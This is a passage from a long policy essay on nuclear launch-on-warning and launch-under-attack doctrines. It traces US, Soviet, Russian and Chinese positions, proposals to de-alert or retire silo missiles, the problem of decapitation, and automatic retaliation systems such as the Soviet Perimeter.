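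Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was then helping to negotiate limits on strategic weapons, gave the idea its lasting form in 1970. He told Kissinger that if the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He thought the country could achieve this fairly easily by the mid-1970s. Brown admitted that it was not a "sure tactic," and he did not necessarily want to make it a doctrine. Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the country into it. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, objected that it might encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis.

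At a National Security Council meeting under President Ford in December 1975, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, argued that Minutemen launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called such a posture "accident prone." Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders wanted to keep Moscow guessing about whether the United States had the policy, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational." The Air Force also planned a demonstration launch of a Minuteman from California in response to data from a warning satellite. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, canceled it, perhaps because it was too controversial.

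The option entered the war plan under President Carter, with Brown as defense secretary. A 1978 Pentagon study found that a credible capability might strengthen deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders, but rejected it as a substitute for modernizing the ICBM force. A targeting review then proposed a special launch-under-attack option using only ICBMs. Brown's department called it "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and expected it to be ready in 1981 or 1982, but a Minuteman-only option took effect on October 1, 1979, in SIOP-5D, the newest version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan. William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, tried unsuccessfully to have it removed.

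That winter the physicist Richard Garwin, a former government science adviser, made the case in the journal *International Security* for launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. He asked in his title whether it could "redress" the vulnerability of the Minuteman. Iklé attacked the idea in the Washington Post a few months later.

Two presidential directives then set the official position. In Presidential Directive 59, of July 1980, Carter required "pre-planned options" for launching vulnerable ICBMs before they were hit, but he did not make launch on warning US policy. In National Security Decision Directive 13, of 1981, Reagan said the United States must not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner." He also wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond to a warning, and he told the military to be ready to launch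 the bombers, which could be recalled after takeoff.

The option grew despite this careful wording. Brown had first supported an attack by ICBMs alone, but Strategic Air Command later convinced him that the war plan's objectives also required bombers and submarines. During the 1980s, the planners expanded the limited option into a major attack by all three.

### Having the option and depending on it

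A country has the capability to launch before impact if its sensors, command links and missiles are fast enough. Its leaders can leave their intentions ambiguous by declining to say whether they would use it. The country depends on the capability only if waiting would leave it unable to retaliate. One test of dependence is whether it could still retaliate if its leader did nothing for an hour. The United States could still devastate an attacker with its submarines at sea, so it can have the capability and keep others guessing without depending on it. A country with all its weapons in silos might have to depend on it.

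Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND recommended roughly this combination in 1975. They wanted the United States to be technically able to launch its ICBMs before impact, so that no enemy would dare assume it could not. But they advised against announcing this as a policy, because critics would attack it as dangerous and unstable. They also did not think saving the ICBMs was important enough to require a president to launch.

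In practice, it is hard to have the option of launching early without coming to depend on it. Blair recalled that in the early 1970s, years before launch under attack appeared in the war plan, "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing." This was partly because planners had assigned the Minutemen mainly to "time-urgent" targets such as missile sites and bomber bases, which they wanted to destroy before the enemy could use them. If the Minutemen were destroyed in their silos, the United States could still retaliate, but it could not complete that part of the plan. A president could therefore deter an attack without early launch, but the officers who briefed the president needed it to carry out the plan.

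Ambiguity is also risky. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms talks in 1970, granted that Soviet uncertainty about US intentions could have "some deterrent value," but he thought it riskier, on balance, for Moscow to hold a "mistaken view" of American policy. An enemy that believes the United States may launch on the basis of sensor data has to worry about American sensor errors, and may respond by preparing to launch its own missiles on warning.

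### The American posture in 2026

The Trump administration has decided not to write a new nuclear posture review, the document recent presidents have used to set out their nuclear policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on March 3, 2026, that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term "was very good," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That policy, from 2018, limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances," which could include major non-nuclear attacks, and does not rule out using nuclear weapons first. The 2018 review also kept part of the force on daily alert and kept the option of prompt launch. After Colby's endorsement, it is unclear whether the Biden administration's statement that the country "does not rely on" launch under attack still describes US policy.

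Two weeks later another Pentagon official told Congress about a narrower "nuclear strategy review." It concerns how many weapons the United States needs to deter Russia and China at the same time, and whether it needs more shorter-range ones, according to *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026). The review does not seem to cover how quickly the missiles should be able to launch.

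In a 2015 fact sheet, the State Department denied that the United States has a launch-on-warning doctrine but defended keeping its missiles on alert, giving the usual official reasons. As Cheng (2025) summarizes them in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, prompt launch helps the ICBMs survive, and keeping them always on alert avoids having to put them back on alert in a crisis, which could be destabilizing.

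As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called for taking as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status," and Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of launch under attack in US planning, but neither president took the missiles off alert. Burr notes that from 1996 Congress's annual defense acts barred the executive branch from doing so.

Adam Lowther, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, and Derek Williams, an Air Force bomber officer, defend the option more fully in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They wrote it for War on the Rocks soon after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. They argue that the option exists mainly to deter an attack, since Vladimir Putin cannot know whether his warheads would hit empty silos, and only secondarily to save the missiles. They also insist that it is not a posture or a doctrine, because nothing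 obliges a president to use it.

Lowther and Williams also make a tactical argument. If the missiles were off alert, Russia could attack the silos, check by satellite which ones had survived and then attack those again. If the missiles were on alert, Russia would have to fire everything it needed in the first wave, because the survivors might launch before a second wave arrived. That is a good argument for keeping missiles on alert, but it does not show that they must launch before the first impact, since an alert force that rode out the first wave could also fire before the second. Lowther and Williams treat alert status and launch before impact as one question because they believe that a president could prove the option to launch before impact was gone only by taking the missiles off alert.

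They also concede that, at the force levels of the time, Russia would have needed more than its entire ICBM force to destroy the American one. They worry about what might happen if Russia deployed many more warheads. With New START gone, no treaty now prevents that buildup. They also fear that conventional cruise missiles could destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port, which would leave the president more reliant on the silo-based missiles.

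Lowther and Williams reject critics' description of the American posture as a hair trigger, arguing that a mistaken launch would require several technical and human failures at once. They compare the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes but no hole runs through the whole stack. The false warnings that critics cite are all decades old, they argue, and another safeguard caught each mistake. The United States has had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons, and none led to a nuclear explosion or a war.

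Supporters are right that no sensor can launch a missile by itself and that a president has to give the order, but critics mainly object to how little time the president has to decide. The 32 accidents are evidence about the safety of the weapons and have little bearing on the reliability of warnings. A record of mistakes caught in time is reassuring, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely the next mistake is to be missed, especially if the safeguards share computers or command centers. Blair's account of officers notifying Bush and Obama of ambiguous threats also suggests that hard cases continued after the Cold War.

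Lowther and Williams, like their opponents, would prefer a force that could survive a first strike, so that leaders did not have to decide on incomplete information. Lowther and Williams would build mobile ICBMs, harden more facilities and disperse bombers on nuclear alert. Until the United States does so, they want it to keep the option of launching under attack, which is close to what Brown's department meant by an interim measure in the 1970s.

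### Russia's "reliable data"

Russia's 2020 doctrine permits launch on warning if there is "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies. The 2024 revision added a clause on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, but this clause applies only once they cross the Russian border.

Specialists disagree about whether the wording describes what Russia would prefer to do. The National Security Archive says Putin's October 2018 remarks strongly suggest a "counter-strike on warning" posture. Podvig doubts it in an April 2019 post titled *Does Russia Have a Launch-on-Warning Posture? The Soviet Union Didn't*. If he is right that the wording is partly a bluff, Moscow is creating uncertainty without committing itself to launch, much as Reagan did in 1981.

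Russia has a motive for firing early. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, argue that Russian fears of an American first strike became especially acute after 2017. Moscow worries that the United States could attack with both precise conventional missiles and nuclear weapons, then use missile defenses against whatever Russia fired back. Such an attack would succeed, even if some Russian weapons survived, if Russia could no longer be certain of inflicting unacceptable damage with them.

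Kaushal and Dolzikova observe that states that fear a first strike tend to adopt launch on warning. Their study is mainly about shorter-range nuclear weapons, and where direct evidence is thin, they infer what Russian planners have probably concluded. The study is therefore better evidence of why Moscow might want the option than of the procedure its officers would follow.

### China's early warning counterstrike

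Kaushal and Dolzikova call China an exception to their rule, because for decades it planned to retaliate only after an attack even though its arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China may be moving away from that policy. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* reported that China probably made progress in 2024 towards its version of launch on warning, the "early warning counterstrike."

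The department bases this judgment on China's sensors, missiles and training. China launched two more satellites with probable infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, about as fast as the American system in Blair's timeline. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert while the missiles are still thousands of kilometers away. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center, as they would have to do in a real counterstrike. The department believes China has loaded more than 100 solid-fueled missiles of the DF-31 family into its new silos, very likely for such a counterstrike.

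Some of these claims are hard to check from outside. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the silo fields with commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to confirm that China has loaded 100 silos. The Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. Korda adds that if the Pentagon's account of the sensors is accurate, China is building a system that, like those of the United States and Russia, uses radar to check satellite data.

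*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) concludes that China has the sensors, alert forces and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet. Cheng, writing a month later, thinks China is probably adopting one, but she does not know how many silos it would involve or how much confirmation Chinese leaders would demand. She expects Xi Jinping to be reluctant to give commanders advance authority to launch, because he has centralized power and doubts the military's reliability. His doubts have some basis, since the U.S. Department of Defense links corruption in military procurement to defects that include malfunctioning lids on missile silos, which could prevent a launch within minutes.

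Beijing has acknowledged parts of this program without calling it launch on warning. In a white paper of November 27, 2025, the Chinese government listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it was improving. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, points out that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* offers a more reassuring interpretation, that China is securing its ability to retaliate and believes this makes a decapitating first strike less likely.

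China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, neither confirmed nor denied the loaded silos when asked about them on December 23. He accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces, and repeated that China keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and will not use nuclear weapons first (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025*, 2025). Two days later, a defense ministry spokesman accused Washington of gross interference in China's internal affairs (Xinhua, *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'*, 2025).

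China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese experts and officials have disagreed about whether launching on warning would break that promise. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from the Chinese military's academy quoted by Cheng, allows a counterattack after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles but before they explode, and treats this as consistent with no first use. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university also treat early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. They like it because China could act without first absorbing a nuclear explosion. The 2020 edition omits the passage but still stresses alertness and rapid response. Cheng suspects that the military wants to be able to launch before impact without binding itself to do so.

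Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, disagreed. He said launch on warning would violate no first use and called on every nuclear state to give up the practice.

The disagreement is partly about whether a country uses a nuclear weapon when it launches the missile or when the warhead explodes. If an enemy's nuclear missiles are already in the air, it seems reasonable to say that the enemy has used nuclear weapons first. But China would be acting on a warning, and Cheng notes that the warning could be false or the missiles conventional. In either case China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating. If China plans to launch on warning, its ability to keep its no-first-use promise therefore depends on how reliable its sensors are.

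## The case for waiting until an attack is confirmed

Critics of launch on warning agree with its supporters that the prospect of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but they do not think retaliation has to be fast. A government is deterred by the certainty that attacking would cause it to lose its cities, and it gains nothing if it loses them a day later. A country that can guarantee retaliation can therefore wait until warheads have exploded on its soil, and its leaders never have to do anything irreversible because of a sensor report.

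Robert McNamara, who had refused to launch on warning as defense secretary, still held this view in 1983, when he published the New York Times article "No Second Use—Until." Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, nuclear researchers at MIT, argue from probability in *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks. If an attack is real, they reason, the United States will retaliate whether or not it waits. The option to launch early therefore makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. Launching early also saves no American lives, because the enemy's warheads will land anyway.

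The argument about false warnings depends on someone surviving to order the retaliation, and the argument about lives depends on the enemy having already fired everything it means to fire. If the enemy has kept missiles in reserve, a quick counterattack might destroy some of them on the ground. Strategists call this damage limitation, and Pavel Podvig considers it the main mission of the US nuclear force. He argues in *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2021) that use-or-lose pressure affects only states that plan to fight this way. A state that wants only to retaliate already expects to lose most of its missiles, so it has no reason to hurry.

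### American objections

Some American officials had doubts from the start. Around 1960, NATO's commander wanted a missile force that could survive an attack and also react within two to five minutes of a warning. Gerard Smith, then the State Department's head of policy planning, questioned why a force that could survive an attack would need "instant reaction." In 1970, while leading the American delegation to the arms talks, Smith asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems, which he thought would be very dangerous.

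Pentagon analysts concluded in a 1978 study of ICBM modernization that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." They were also concerned that if an attack cut off the president, authority would have to pass almost at once to a surviving successor who knew the situation. The president and every possible successor would need to understand the warning systems thoroughly beforehand. The targeting review that recommended a launch-under-attack option also warned of accidental war, and of forcing a president to "use or lose" the missiles when other choices were available.

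William Odom, a lieutenant colonel working for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote his memorandum in the fall of 1979, after the option had entered the war plan. His first objection was that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack. A few weeks later, on November 9, a training tape caused warning displays to show a huge Soviet attack. The incident partly supported his objection, but the National Security Archive points out that the warning satellites and other sensors also helped officers establish that the attack was not real.

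Odom also objected to the targets. The option aimed the Minutemen at Soviet silos and some conventional military sites, but many of the silos would be empty after a Soviet attack. The United States would risk a "major Soviet response" in order to destroy empty silos. Soviet commanders might have held some missiles back, but planners who chose the targets in advance could not know which silos would still be full.

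Odom's last objection was that launching early to save the missiles could weaken the main retaliation. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, blast and radiation from the first American warheads would destroy many of those arriving behind them, an effect known as fratricide. Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Harold Brown, the defense secretary, to revoke the option, but the Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

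Planners could have answered the last two objections by changing the targets and timing of the strikes. They could do much less about the quality of the warning or the few minutes left to decide, and later critics concentrated on those. Fred Iklé, who had called the posture accident prone in 1975, titled his Washington Post article of June 24, 1980, "The Growing Risk of War by Accident." Three weeks earlier, a faulty computer chip had put 200 nonexistent missiles on NORAD's screens. Iklé soon joined the Reagan administration, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of the arms buildup. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, published a critique in Scientific American in 1984, as hints spread that the option had become part of Pentagon policy.

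Bruce Blair worked on the subject longest. He wrote a study of command problems and launch on warning for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and the Pentagon classified the study so highly that nobody has since been able to find it. In 2020 he called for the United States to give up launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons. He feared a reckless president, but he also thought the rehearsed procedures could "steamroll" a careful one into choosing a prepared strike. Three former heads of Strategic Command, Generals George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have also argued for abandoning launch under attack.

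### How the Soviet Union decided to wait

Soviet leaders faced the same choice in the late 1960s and decided to ride out an attack. They had about 1,000 light UR-100 missiles and 200 heavy R-36s, in silos so weak that striking first was the only way to be sure of using them. The argument over what to build next became known as the "small civil war."

Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, wanted to keep large numbers of simple missiles in cheap silos and rely on the option of preemption. Sergei Afanasyev, the minister in charge of the missile industry, supported him, as did Vladimir Chelomey, who had designed the UR-100. Their opponents thought it unreasonable to depend on missiles that an attack could easily destroy. They included Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of the industry's main research institute, and Leonid Smirnov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission. Dmitry Ustinov, a powerful Communist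 Party secretary, also supported them.

A commission of scientists, officers and industrialists led by the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh studied the question for more than a year. It strongly recommended hardening the silos and retaliating only after an attack. The Defense Council, the top leadership's military body, adopted this policy in July 1969. The military accepted it reluctantly, and Chelomey changed sides.

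The decision led to new silos, missiles and command systems. Multiple warheads made sense for a force that expected heavy losses, because if only a handful of 200 heavy missiles survived, each would be far more useful with ten warheads than with one. American analysts saw these missiles as preparation for a first strike. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to show that the missiles were much less accurate than US intelligence believed. He also documents protective measures that a force built to strike first would have needed much less. Soviet engineers designed guidance systems to work after a nuclear attack on the silo, and the government paid for underground nuclear tests and a costly redesign of the electronics to protect missiles against radiation.

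Soviet leaders had several reasons not to depend on warning. In 1969 they had only a few radars, built for missile defense, and later radars still left little time to decide. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the hardened silos, so Soviet leaders could expect many of their own missiles to survive. It is less clear whether they ever considered launch on warning. Podvig says in his 2021 account that they did not, but in his 2025 paper he says they considered and rejected it.

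The designers of the new command system had to make sure orders could reach the few missiles left after an attack, without making a mistaken launch more likely. They studied how the number of people involved in a decision affected reliability. They also required that an unauthorized launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

The Soviet Union never fully funded the hardened silos that this policy required. In 1979 about 40 percent of its 1,398 silos were still soft, able to withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and only 334 could withstand 1,500. US intelligence estimated that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 or more.

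### From ride-out to launch from under attack

By the early 1980s American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten even hardened Soviet silos. Soviet planners responded by preparing to launch from under attack, once the first warheads had exploded. Because even a well-coordinated attacker cannot hit every silo at once, many missiles would have a few minutes to launch between the first explosion elsewhere and the arrival of the warheads aimed at them.

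To use those minutes, the Soviet Union kept the gyroscopes in its silo missiles spinning and connected the silos to command centers by cable. It also required new missiles to be able to launch while warheads were hitting neighboring silos. Podvig told the National Security Archive that a missile could leave its silo two and a half to three minutes after surviving a nuclear strike, including a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle.

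A warning could now prompt leaders to send the preliminary command, but the launch order still had to wait for explosions. A false alarm could therefore cause a dangerous alert without leading to war. Podvig writes that even if the General Staff had acted on the false alarm of September 1983, the most it could have done was transmit the preliminary command.

The Soviet Union still relied mainly on mobile missiles to retaliate after riding out a whole attack. *A note on mobile missiles* (Podvig, 2021) translates a Soviet document from about 1990, *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования* ("Note on mobile missile systems"). According to the document, mobile missiles would carry out 90 percent of the land-based force's tasks if the force rode out the attack first, while silo missiles would carry out more than 70 percent in a launch from under attack. About a fifth of the mobile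 regiments were on patrol or in field positions at any time. The land-based force could destroy up to 80 targets in retaliation. Planners wanted to raise that number to 200 and expected it to reach 150 by 2000.

In his 2025 paper, Podvig cites this note for an estimate that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets. The note gives no survival rate, but its other figures are roughly consistent with his. The Soviet Union had 243 single-warhead missiles on trucks and 24 ten-warhead missiles on trains. If 40 of these 267 missiles survived, or 15 percent, and three of the 40 were on a train, they would carry 67 warheads. Mobile missiles would account for 90 percent of the 80 targets, or 72, which is slightly more than they could hit even if every surviving warhead worked.

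Podvig calls the goal of 200 targets arbitrary because he sees no way that the ability to hit 200 would deter an attack better than the ability to hit 80. The prospect of losing 80 cities or major bases would deter almost any government, and a force that needs to hit so few targets can suffer enormous losses and still retaliate. But Soviet planners wanted to be able to hit more than 80, and they did not expect mobile missiles to stay safe. They worried that American satellites would be able to find the launchers after 2000, so they began research on silos about 50 times as strong as their best existing ones. They also planned to halve the number of regiments on patrol because they feared sabotage. A country that intends to wait has to keep spending to protect its forces as its opponent's weapons and sensors improve.

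This history shows that a major nuclear power could plan to wait, but it does not prove that Soviet leaders would have waited. During the Carter administration, US intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could launch in about three minutes, fast enough for either launch on warning or launch under attack. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of both. He argues that planners preferred to wait, relying largely on one official's papers and on interviews with former officials. Blair reached the opposite conclusion about the later Soviet period, and Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* says the 2020 doctrine confirms that Russia would launch on warning today.

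### Dropping the option from the war plan

The simplest American proposal would leave every missile where it is and ready to fire. Planners would delete the options for launching before impact, briefers would stop offering them to the president, and crews would stop rehearsing them. A president could still order a launch once sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions. The change would bring American practice close to the Soviet launch from under attack. It also seems compatible with Congress's requirement to keep 400 ICBMs on alert.

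If the United States waits, it could lose much of its silo force. Montoya and Kemp accept this but argue that the loss would matter less than it seems because there would also be fewer useful targets. They estimate that a full attack on Russia's nuclear forces would take 300 of the 400 Minuteman warheads, leaving 100 for leadership, industry and other targets. If Russia had fired all its missiles, there would be nothing useful for those 300 warheads to hit, and by their calculations about 100 Minutemen would survive even then. The argument is strongest if Russia fires everything. If it held many missiles back, more Minutemen would probably survive, but more of the original targets would remain too. The roughly 1,000 warheads on American submarines are a stronger reason to wait, at least if the aim is to punish an attack rather than disarm the attacker.

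If the United States gave up launch on warning, nobody outside its government could verify the change. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, considers this an advantage, because an enemy planning a first strike could not be sure that the missiles would still be in their silos when its warheads arrived. The United States would keep some of the deterrent value of launch on warning without the risk of a mistaken launch. But Russia could not be sure of the change either, and so might not relax its own posture. The group estimates that one country giving up launch on warning alone would cut the risk of accidental war roughly in half, but this would be true only if both countries were equally likely to launch by mistake.

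In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, proposes that the American and Russian presidents give up launch on warning together. He admits that neither side could verify the decision at first, but compares it to the two countries' unverified agreement not to aim missiles at each other, which both trusted. He also proposes that they stop practicing launch on warning in exercises, which outsiders might be able to observe. A month later, a group of American and Russian generals made a similar appeal, arguing that errors become more likely when tensions are high and time is short (Common Dreams, *US and Russian Generals Call for Reducing Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, 2015).

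If official policy ruled out launch on warning, a frightened president could still order it, because the missiles would still be ready and the warning would still arrive in time.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making physical changes so that missiles cannot launch for hours or days. Technicians might remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, or put heavy obstacles on the silo lids. A president who received a false warning could then not launch those missiles before the mistake became clear. *Reykjavik Revisited*, a volume from the Hoover Institution, argues that de-alerting would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch "to negligible proportions."

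The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) proposes taking only the land-based missiles off alert and removing rapid-launch options from war plans. Submarines at sea could stay on alert, since there is no pressure to launch their missiles on warning. The organization would prefer Russia to do the same but thinks the United States should not wait for it.

Partial measures may achieve little. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) concluded that a proposal to leave each country about 500 warheads on high alert would not lower the risk, because Russia's forces would be about as vulnerable to a first strike as before. Russian leaders would therefore have no less reason to fire early.

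Officials usually object that de-alerting would make a crisis worse. If one country began putting its missiles back on alert, the other might take this as preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. The country that finished first would have a brief advantage and might be tempted to use it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, replies that a country that had truly given up launch on warning would have no reason to put its missiles back on alert, so there could be no race to do so. It adds that alert missiles are most likely to cause a disaster in a crisis, when false or ambiguous warnings are more dangerous.

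This is a good answer to the claim that the United States would have to re-alert its weapons, but it does not show that a president would choose not to. In a severe crisis, advisers would probably urge the president to return every available weapon to alert, and an enemy might see the work under way. The answer also depends on the other country having enough survivable weapons to stay calm. A country with most of its missiles in silos might still feel it had to race to re-alert.

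Unlike dropping the option to launch on warning, de-alerting would also keep silo missiles from launching after the first explosions, while the rest of the attack is still on its way. If a missile needs a day's work before it can fire, technicians would have to restore it after the attack, perhaps in a radioactive missile field.

Verification creates a further difficulty, because if inspectors confirmed that the missiles could not fire, an attacker would know it too. Podvig has argued that verification therefore hinders effective de-alerting. In his policy paper *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he argues for unilateral action and rejects intrusive inspections under the heading "Trust And Do Not Verify." He also opposes helping Russia repair its warning system, because upgrades would add complexity and make officers more confident in its reports. This contradicts the usual assumption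 that better sensors make everyone safer. He would rather help Russia adopt procedures that do not depend on warning.

### Retiring the land-based missiles

The United States could also remove the cause of the pressure by retiring its ICBMs and relying on submarines, with bombers in support. It could close silos as their Minuteman missiles aged instead of replacing the missiles. After an attack, a president or successor could take hours or days to decide, then send the order to submarines at sea. In 1970, Paul Nitze, a hawk on most nuclear questions, listed "move entirely to sea" among the possible answers to silo vulnerability. Before becoming defense secretary in 2017, General James Mattis argued that the country did not need the silo missiles because its submarines were undetectable.

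Defenders of the silos reply that they act as a sponge. An attacker might aim two warheads at each of the 400 silos, and if the silos were gone, it could use those 800 warheads on something else. Podvig doubts that Russia aims at the silos at all, though he admits this is a guess. If he is right, retiring them would free no warheads. But even if Russia does target the silos, it would have roughly 1,000 of its about 1,800 deployed warheads left for other targets, including cities. The silos protect American cities only if attacking them would leave Russia short of warheads.

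Advocates of retiring the silo-based missiles have a weaker answer to Peters's point that, without the silos, a few weapons could destroy the bombers on the ground and the submarines in port. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, but an enemy would no longer have to begin with an unmistakably massive nuclear attack.

Relying on submarines also means trusting that no enemy will learn to find them. Montoya and Kemp say there is no evidence that this is happening, and that enough silo missiles would survive to retaliate even if it did. Dropping launch under attack is easier to defend than retiring the silo missiles, because it keeps both forces, so one could still retaliate if the other failed.

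### If the leaders do not survive

All these proposals depend on someone being able to give the order to retaliate after an attack. The Biden administration's 2022 policy review said that US nuclear forces could withstand an initial attack, but surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can command them. Blair opposed launch on warning, but he also thought that riding out an attack could lead to "command paralysis."

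Blair's pessimism came from experience. As a launch officer in 1973, he expected Soviet warheads to destroy his underground control center or cut it off from higher command. The best hope was Looking Glass, an airborne command post that was always in flight, but its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam. Studies at the time predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilots unable to steer within minutes. Blair believed that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have crippled the whole command system. The military later protected the aircraft against the pulse, but in 2020 he still expected the network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, while submarines could last for weeks or months.

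An attacker could not be sure of such a collapse, and a few surviving links might be enough for a devastating retaliation. Supporters of launch on warning say that uncertainty about an American response deters an attack, and the same reasoning applies to a policy of waiting. But American leaders would be uncertain too, and in a crisis they might not be willing to let the enemy strike first.

For decades the United States dealt with this danger partly through pre-delegation. Blair reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior commanders advance authority to retaliate, or left earlier instructions in place. The authority applied only if the commanders had lost contact with the country's leaders and had confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. This made it easier for a president to wait, but it also gave military officers enormous power. A former deputy head of Strategic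 Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack. President Clinton withdrew this authority in about 1993, and Blair expected the question of delegation to come up again whenever a president chose to ride out an attack.

Blair proposed building a command system that could survive an attack and keep working for as long as the submarines. Until such a system exists, advocates of waiting for confirmation have no complete answer to the threat of decapitation. Soviet planners tried to address that threat with their reserve command post and the Perimeter system.

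## The case for automatic retaliation

A government that fears decapitation can arrange for its forces to retaliate without orders from its leaders. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it restores deterrence when a human decision is least dependable, either because an attack has killed the leaders or because it leaves them too little time to decide. An enemy might strike the capital hoping to destroy it before anyone there can order retaliation, but it loses that incentive if the missiles will launch anyway.

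### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took the idea to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a doomsday machine, a device able to kill everyone on earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. No enemy could doubt that retaliation would follow or hope to talk anyone out of it.

Kahn did not want anyone to build the machine. He thought a deterrent should, among other things, frighten the enemy, work without fail, cost little and resist accidents. His machine could do better than real bombers and missiles on most of his criteria, but it failed on control, because nobody could limit the killing if an enemy attacked anyway or a fault set the machine off. Kahn meant the example to show that a government has to judge a deterrent partly by what happens when deterrence fails. He also meant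 it as a criticism of strategists who were content to rely on mutual annihilation, since their plans differed from the machine mainly in how many people they would kill.

Proposed real-world systems would fire existing missiles at an attacker. They share some of the machine's certainty and, to varying degrees, its lack of control.

### How Perimeter would order a launch

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automatic retaliation system that any country is known to have built. The Soviet Union designed it to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had killed the leaders or cut their communications.

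Perimeter could not order a launch until Soviet leaders sent a preliminary command, which gave the crew of a reserve command post permission to order a launch under set conditions. According to Podvig, the crew had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a working paper on automated nuclear threats, describes how radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors would register an explosion, after which the system would test its link to the leadership. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to the crew in the bunker.

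According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers staffed that bunker. They would launch command rockets carrying radio transmitters, and each rocket would broadcast the launch order as it flew across the country. Missiles in their silos could receive the order directly, even if every headquarters in between had been destroyed. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) identifies the rocket as the 15A11, a modified UR-100 missile, and adds that the order would also go to missiles on submarines.

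The Soviet military appears to have tested the whole sequence on November 13, 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009) recounts that a missile was launched from Kapustin Yar and a heavy SS-18 followed about forty minutes later from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but nobody in the West saw anything unusual in them.

### What is documented and what is legend

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists. Ryabikhin reports that the Defense Ministry's website dates its introduction to 1986, and that General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty. Officials have said almost nothing about how it works. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software runs its central component, but calls it unconfirmed.

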